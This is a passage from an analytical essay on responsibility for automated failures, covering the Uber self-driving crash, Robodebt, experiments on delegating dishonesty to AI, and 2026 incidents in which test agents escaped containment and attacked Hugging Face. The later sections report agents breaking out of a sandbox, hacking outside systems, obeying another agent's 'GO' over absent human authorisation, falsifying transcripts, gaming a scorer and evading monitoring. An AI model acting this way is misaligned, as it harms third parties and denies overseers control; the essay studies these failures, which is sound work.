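| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
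| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Perhaps nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. That part of the failure fits Matthias's description of learning machines. But people had chosen the rules that made the mistake so dangerous. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people doing that, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

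The one-second pause was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms. If the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber also had the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

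That left the operator, who was alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, two people had ridden in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, still used two people. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

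Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

Most of these decisions had a reason, and each was easier to accept while other safeguards remained. A one-second pause matters less if the Volvo's own emergency braking is working, and switching that off matters less if two people are watching the road. By March 2018, safety depended on one person supervising a system that seldom required her to intervene. Research consistently finds that people do this kind of work badly and get worse at noticing failures as they become rarer.

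The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors, and noted that drugs may have influenced her decision.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Within two weeks Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney, who had taken over the case from the county where the crash happened, said there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

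Uber corrected the failure much faster. It stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, and changed the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

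Uber had made most of the technical repairs more than four years before the criminal case ended, which is strong evidence that repair need not wait for a finding of fault. Uber's response is weaker evidence that institutions catch failures early, because the company had already caught operators on their phones but did not monitor them properly until after the fatal crash.

States also responded unevenly to the crash. Pennsylvania published guidance for companies testing self-driving cars in July 2018, and its officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB completed its report, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still allowed other companies to test as Uber had.

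### How well the "moral crumple zone" fits

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) took the title term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming an operator who had limited control over an automated system protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009. The journalist John Naughton applied it to Uber's operator in an Observer column reposted on his blog, Memex 1.1.

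The comparison is only partly right. The operator had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to stop. She knew that her job was to watch the road and that Uber's rules forbade using a phone. She met both the control and knowledge conditions, so blaming her was not a mistake.

Uber expected its operators to record unusual events on the tablet, which meant occasionally looking away from the road. If the operator had looked down in those same seconds to record a stopped school bus, Herzberg would still have died, but the operator would have been doing her job. Prosecuting her would then have been a much clearer case of what Elish describes.

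Elish's idea fits better with the fact that nobody else was charged. The operator's guilt did not rule out blame for others. Managers at Uber decided to put one person in each car and chose how often to review the recordings after they had found operators using phones. They could foresee the kind of failure that followed, and under Thompson's tests for officials' excuses, negligent ignorance would not excuse them. The NTSB did not identify these managers because its job is to prevent accidents. The remaining problem is mostly one of evidence, not a responsibility gap. Whether any of those decisions was criminal is a separate question, since a person can be to blame for something that is not a crime.

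Blaming only the operator would also have been a poor guide to preventing similar crashes, since the remedy would have been more conscientious staff. Most of the changes Uber made were to things she had no power over, such as the braking rules and the number of people in the car.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Anyone could check Robodebt's central calculation by hand, and the system used no machine learning. Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on how much they earn each fortnight. The tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period, such as a year. Robodebt averaged that total over the period and treated the average as the person's actual earnings for every fortnight.

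Suppose a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no income. She has earned $20,800 over 26 fortnights, an average of $800. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $300 a fortnight. Using that average as her income implies that the government overpaid her by $250 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. She receives a demand for $3,250, although she owes nothing.

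Officials had used averages before, but staff had normally made further enquiries. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government also passed some debts to private collectors.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, published its *Report* in 2023. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the commission found that the scheme's calculations were inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts at more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars. The government demanded this money from about 433,000 people and collected roughly $751 million from 381,000 of them.

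### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages would not be consistent with the law. The proposal went to the Cabinet anyway. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), investigated six people's roles in these events and found that an official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission.

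The government expanded the scheme in 2016, and complaints soon followed. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, wrote to the head of her department to object. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry, and NACC found that a second official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averages for everyone else. In 2018 outside lawyers drafted advice that the practice was unlawful. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, as it was conceding a test case in the Federal Court.

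Correction therefore took more than four years from the first debts in 2015, and nearly five from the first legal warning. The department's own lawyers had detected the problem and traced its source before the scheme started, so neither task was the difficulty. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devoted part of its report to the checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, including the tribunal and the Ombudsman. The tribunal could cancel the debt in an individual case but could not end the scheme. The people who could end the scheme expected it to save the government a large amount of money.

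The argument that organisations correct failures because failures hurt them is weaker when the harm is easy to overlook and the victims cannot leave. Uber faced public outrage within hours of a death that nobody could overlook. Robodebt's victims each received a letter that looked like a private matter between them and the government, and they could not switch to another provider. A firm whose collection agent makes small errors in its favour may have as little reason to look for those errors as the Australian government did.

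### What happened to the officials

In June 2020 the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised for Robodebt, which officials had designed when he was minister for social services. His government promised to cancel or refund debts based on averaged income, and later that year it settled a class action for a further $112 million in compensation. In 2025 a new government agreed to pay victims another $475 million, which, like the earlier refunds and compensation, came from public funds.

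Findings about individuals took longer. In a sealed chapter of its 2023 report, the Royal Commission referred people for possible civil or criminal proceedings, and it sent six names to NACC. In June 2024 NACC declined to investigate them. In a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, it said that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated investigations could be oppressive and lead to inconsistent results. It added that it could not punish anyone, whereas the Public Service Commission could secure sanctions. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that the Public Service Commission had by then found seven current and former officials in breach of their obligations. The final number was twelve. Agency heads could fine, reprimand or demote those who still worked for the government, but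 not those who had left.

NACC arranged for an independent reconsideration after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest in the 2024 decision, and it opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Aviation investigators accept a similar trade-off when they keep their conclusions out of the courts so that problems are fixed sooner. NACC's investigation began more than five years after the scheme had ended, so it could only help to establish the truth. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argues that it did even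 this poorly, because the commission heard its witnesses in private.

Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reported that the welfare agency took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne woman, in 2017, and that she called the decision not to prosecute "grossly disappointing".

The two inquiries also reached different conclusions about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask the obvious question of why a proposal that had seemed to need new legislation no longer did. NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison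 conduct* that this clears him of misleading the Cabinet. Part of the disagreement is over the knowledge condition. Being deceived by officials excuses a minister's ignorance only if a careful minister would have been deceived too, and a finding that Morrison was not corrupt does not settle whether one would have been.

None of this makes Robodebt a responsibility gap. Investigators identified officials who knew about the legal problem and hid it, and others who had the authority to ask about it and didn't. Some people who worked on the scheme may well have had good excuses, particularly those whom Withnell and Wilson misled, but several others met the conditions for responsibility. The failure was that people were unwilling to act on responsibilities they already had. Thompson's remainder is still present, since it is hard to account fully for unlawful demands against 433,000 people by adding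 up the faults of a dozen officials.

### What people ask machines to do

Withnell and Wilson misled people directly. Anyone who delegates a task to an AI agent may be able to benefit from dishonesty without lying or ordering a lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that tested whether this tempts people to cheat.

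In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. Higher reports earned more money, so participants could gain by lying. In the first experiment, which had about 600 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves and others had to instruct a machine to do it. One group wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Another chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from. A third only set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

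About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules for the machine and between 12% and 16% of those who set the dial. People who chose training examples came in between. Results were similar in a second experiment that let participants decide whether to delegate at all. This is probably because the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about what the machine will do.

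In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a large language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty in the die task, roughly four in ten people complied, while GPT-4 complied roughly nine times in ten. So even if managers make the same number of dishonest requests, giving the work to machines could more than double the number carried out. Explicit instructions not to cheat at the particular task reduced the models' compliance with dishonest requests but usually did not eliminate it.

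These results matter for correction as well as for blame. An employee who refuses an improper instruction, or complains about it as Taylor did, warns the organisation early. A firm that replaces its clerks with obedient agents loses some of those warnings, though warnings achieve little if managers ignore them, as Robodebt showed.

### How people divide blame with a machine

In other experiments, observers judge a failure that a person and a machine produced together. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues reported in 2020 how people allocate blame when a car with two drivers, one able to override the other, kills a pedestrian. In some versions, one of the drivers was a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both the person and the machine made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise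 would have.

The car and its operator both made errors in Tempe, so the finding suggests that the public would have focused its blame on the operator. It does not explain why only she faced charges, because prosecutors have to apply the criminal law, which does not allow them to charge a car.

Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy (2023) found a different pattern with machines that only give advice. Their 940 participants read about a driver helped by a warning system, which used AI in some versions but not in others. Participants judged that the AI system shared responsibility with the driver and that the ordinary system did not, even though they regarded both as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company could deflect some criticism from its staff just by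 describing its software as AI.

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what mattered in the Tempe crash and Robodebt. A participant who cheats on a die roll takes a little money from researchers, whereas Robodebt took thousands of dollars from people who could not afford it. Participants act once, usually alone, with no career to protect. The language models in the die experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may more often refuse to cheat. In the blame studies, participants read a short and complete account of who made which error. The public waited 20 months for such an account of the Tempe crash and, for one of Robodebt, until nearly eight years after the first debts.

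## Detection, disclosure and correction in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and the agents left their test environment to look for ways to cheat. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have each published an account of what happened.

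### Who contributed to the attack

OpenAI chose the task and the conditions. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software by using one particular weakness. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test with certain safeguards off so that the results would show everything the models could do. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The other was a research model for internal use, which its developers had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

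Training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some agents had earned rewards in an earlier training run after they got around tools that didn't work.

ExploitGym's developers had no part in running it, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. The developers still helped to create the conditions in which agents looked for ways to cheat, though nothing suggests that the developers were careless.

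OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

In one exchange that OpenAI quotes, an agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no human had authorised anything. Two employees who behaved like this could both be blamed. If AI agents cannot be blamed, then involving 700 of them does not increase the number of people who might be responsible.

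Some agents refused to join the attack, which they described in their reasoning as unethical. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct but was not running it on these tests. The refusals alerted no one, whereas a clerk's refusal of an improper instruction would at least reach a manager.

In its technical timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes its own weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found. One was an old configuration mistake that greatly widened the agents' access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face owed its customers reasonable security, but its mistakes do not excuse the company whose agents exploited them.

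### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left the first note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission; around this time an internal team noticed such access and activity on the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
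| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems |

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that one can lose track of how good they are at any particular thing. Ignorance is a weak excuse here, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could break into computers. OpenAI had also isolated the test partly to prevent uncontrolled access to outside networks. It could foresee this kind of harm, even though nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

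OpenAI's precautions were perhaps reasonable before May, since it had tested the environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. The precautions are much harder to call reasonable after 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because staff knew by then that agents in an isolated test were communicating with one another.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. But its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May. This resembles the debt case, where the developer and the clerk each had half of the information, but here everyone worked for the same company. As an organised group, OpenAI meets van de Poel's first requirement for a problem of many hands more easily than a supply chain does. It also seems to meet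 Pettit's conditions for blaming a company, since its teams together had the evidence and the control.

An individual may still have been to blame. The on-call staff who advised against stopping the run in June may have known enough to realise they should stop it. Or they may have seen dozens of similar alarms come to nothing, and had no authority to interrupt the researchers. So far, OpenAI has not published enough about the decision for outsiders to tell.

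OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, also differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter public statement says "should have", which, unlike "could have", implies that somebody fell short.

### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. The agents first obtained its private data early on 11 July, and their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, after Hugging Face had cut them off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring, which connected signals from different systems. But according to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, the alerts' priority stayed too low, and nobody put them together in time.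 Both accounts can be true if the monitoring connected the signals late. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know which model had attacked it, so a victim can evidently repair its systems without knowing who was responsible.

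The agents were still running, however, and after losing access to Hugging Face they turned to OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity there. OpenAI's staff began shutting the tests down about five and a half hours later, before they knew of any connection to Hugging Face. In those hours the agents gained administrator control of part of the research systems and read 956 stored secrets.

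OpenAI's staff discovered the connection the next day, when they found login details for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found an OpenAI address. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery his favourite detail of the story. In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but its monitoring had not alerted its staff that the agents were attacking somebody else.

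It took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to OpenAI. Most of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI realised there was something to trace. Once they did, tracing took a day and the first repairs took hours, although OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a related version of the research model on 29 July. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials knew what was wrong from the beginning and took years to act.

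The tracing also depended on cooperation. Both companies had kept logs, and OpenAI had no reason to hide its findings from a company it was already working with. If the swarm had come from a smaller developer with poor records, or from one that preferred to keep quiet, Hugging Face might have seen the same activity in its logs without learning which developer was behind it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but their reasoning assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. In August OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a main cause, but it agreed that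 many agents had kept going because of this mistaken assumption.

What OpenAI needed to fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the solutions, storing them more securely would have removed the incentive. On METR's account, agents given impossible tasks would still have had a reason to tamper with the scorer. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken, and for stopping or asking for clarification.

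### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators could examine only events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July but says it concentrated on the last week. Neither period includes the warning in May.

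METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. It therefore established much about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's employees knew and decided. The only published account of those decisions comes from OpenAI, which writes that the message board was "not apparent to leaders" but does not identify who should have told them. The account shares this defect with the September 11 commission's report.

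Time and scale limited METR too. The transcripts were so long that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. METR found only obvious trials of the technique and thinks it saw over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the relevant week. Still, the agents could edit the record of their own actions, which an aircraft cannot do with its flight recorder.

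OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was left out, except where the report indicates otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that, while drafting, it was aware the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, but it stands by its findings.

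A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for access like that of the NTSB. The comparison is a good one because the NTSB does not need an airline's invitation to investigate, so it can risk displeasing the airline. METR had itself proposed a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and might take weeks or months.

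### How long other incidents stayed hidden

OpenAI's agents also broke into a server that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the main attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

Axios reports that in the following weeks two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Australian government learned on 10 September of an incident on 18 June involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

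In the table, the delay runs from the start of the harm to the day the victim or the public learned of it. A dash marks missing information.

| Incident | Harm began | Who found it | Victim or public learned | Delay | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July; source named 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for the source | Hugging Face closed the flaws; OpenAI stopped the tests and withdrew the research model |
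| Modal customer | 9 July | — | 28 July | 19 days | — |
| Anthropic's tests | April | — | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Anthropic halted external cyber tests |
| Meta's tests | — | — | By 26 August | — | — |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | 84 days | — |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim itself noticed the attack. This is to be expected, since a company under attack has a strong reason to look for the cause, while a developer may not know that its test has reached anyone else. But there are too few dates to establish a pattern.

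The table also omits incidents that nobody noticed and incidents that companies noticed but did not disclose. These omissions probably make the delays look shorter than they are, because the delay for an incident that is still secret has not ended. Anthropic's breaches began about three months before the attack on Hugging Face and became public only after it. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders, the public might have continued to believe that such incidents did not happen. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents escape, because developers have not published how many tests they run.

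### Which reporting duties applied

Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that most existing and proposed AI rules take effect when a company releases a product. The developer mostly decides what happens during internal testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, whether or not the model has been released. But most of its incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the agents physically hurt nobody. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater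 risk of catastrophe.

The falsified transcripts might meet this definition, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But METR found that the agents' reasoning about altering the transcripts was always aimed at the automatic scorer and never at people. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report, and the state could reasonably disagree. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it.

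It is unclear for a different reason whether the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applied. The definition of a serious incident focuses on deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models does not obviously qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, covers such breaches more clearly. Signatories are expected to file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. However, the underlying law covers models put on the European market, and OpenAI never released the research model. The strongest case for a duty to report may therefore rest on the 5% of agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

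Neither set of rules would have required a developer to tell the victim. Reports go to a government office. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of discovering its part in the attack, faster than either deadline. But a developer that stayed silent about a similar break-in might not have broken any AI reporting law.

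### Pauses and inquiries

OpenAI answered for the attack as a company. It identified itself, told the victim, published a detailed account and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". This is close to what Kiener hopes a volunteer will do, and OpenAI did it without waiting for anyone to prove fault. No individual has taken responsibility for the decision of 27 June, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to sue, according to Weil, so a court may never examine whether OpenAI was liable.

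By 25 July the company had also stopped all training and use of the research model. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were expensive, and no regulator had ordered them. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies have their own reasons to correct failures, at least when a failure is public and embarrassing and has damaged the company's own systems.

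In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general from other states asked the company to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, but its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

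OpenAI had already stopped the agents, so none of these inquiries could have helped to do that. But unlike METR, investigators with legal powers can make OpenAI produce its internal messages and can question the people who read the June alarm about what they knew.

### Failures that returned after repair

OpenAI's first repair lasted less than two days. The company brought the rebuilt internal service online early on 6 July with the known weakness blocked, but agents used the service to reach the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The repair had closed one route but had not changed the tasks that gave agents a reason to look for another. It had also erased the message board, which agents recreated the same day.

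The problem recurred on 19 July, when a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the same service. Stopping the agents responsible for a break-in does not help much if other agents can still use what they left behind to get in.

The fixes after July were more thorough. OpenAI removed the service from that research environment, restricted internet access and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like these. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is probably the most useful change, because it reverses the presumption that let the June run continue. OpenAI also says it will clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which is roughly what Thompson meant by putting someone in charge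 of the design.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company tuned that monitoring with hindsight, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well it would catch new kinds of failure. OpenAI staff also received a warning two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

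On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models where those models had access to tools. The public knew about the incident within five days, and the agent did far less damage than those in July. Detection and response had apparently improved a good deal, but OpenAI still could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set.

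## Whether the law can assign liability without a culprit

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage, however carefully it had hired and trained him. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses this comparison to show that the law treats AI agents differently. An agent is not an employee and has no legal duties of its own, so a victim generally has to show that OpenAI or its human staff did something wrong. The law has long held employers and keepers of dangerous animals, such as tigers, liable even when they were not at fault. But most legal claims available to a victim of an AI agent still depend on what somebody knew, intended or should have done.

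### Negligence

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, summarises a negligence claim as requiring a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The failure to take reasonable precautions is the hardest of these to prove against an AI developer, because developers have few settled practices for containing advanced models and hold most of the evidence about what they did.

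Weil thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been unreasonable to relax its models' safeguards for a hacking test, given what it knew and the value of the test. But he wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its staff had looked into an alarm on 27 June and let the run continue. Hugging Face could now argue that OpenAI was careless to let the run continue, or to resume the tests on 7 July, and either argument looks stronger than the one Weil considered.

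Even a clear standard of care leaves some victims without a claim. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm they can expect it to prevent. Suppose the collection firm's agent makes 20 false matches a month and each costs its victim $2,000. A date-of-birth check would cost $5,000 a month and prevent 15 of them, saving $30,000, so the firm is negligent if it omits the check. Having clerks repeat every match would prevent the other five but cost $50,000 to save $10,000. The firm can reasonably do without it, and those five victims have no claim. The firm could also double the number of matches it makes, and so the number of victims, without owing anything more.

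California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The law does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was also at fault, as a law firm's commentary on Mondaq points out. Connecticut has a narrower rule that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

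### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the victim has to show that a product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect harmed her. In principle, the court judges the product rather than the developer's conduct, but American courts that examine a design often ask whether a safer one was feasible and whether the developer considered the risks, so they repeat much of the inquiry they would make in a negligence case.

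A victim can rarely identify the part of a trained model that caused an error, so she may do better to criticise the system around it. If a collection agent files reports without checking dates of birth, checking them is an obvious safer alternative, even if nobody can explain why the model selected one name over another.

She must also persuade the court that the agent is a product. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues for new state laws in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) and says developers take advantage of courts' uncertainty about this. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. The claims concerned the product's design and whether harm was foreseeable, among other things. The court did not decide whether they were true.

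A New Jersey bill, A5607, which was still in committee in November, would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes the bill as covering injuries to users. On that description, it would not cover the woman who lost her mortgage offer, because she never used the agent that reported her.

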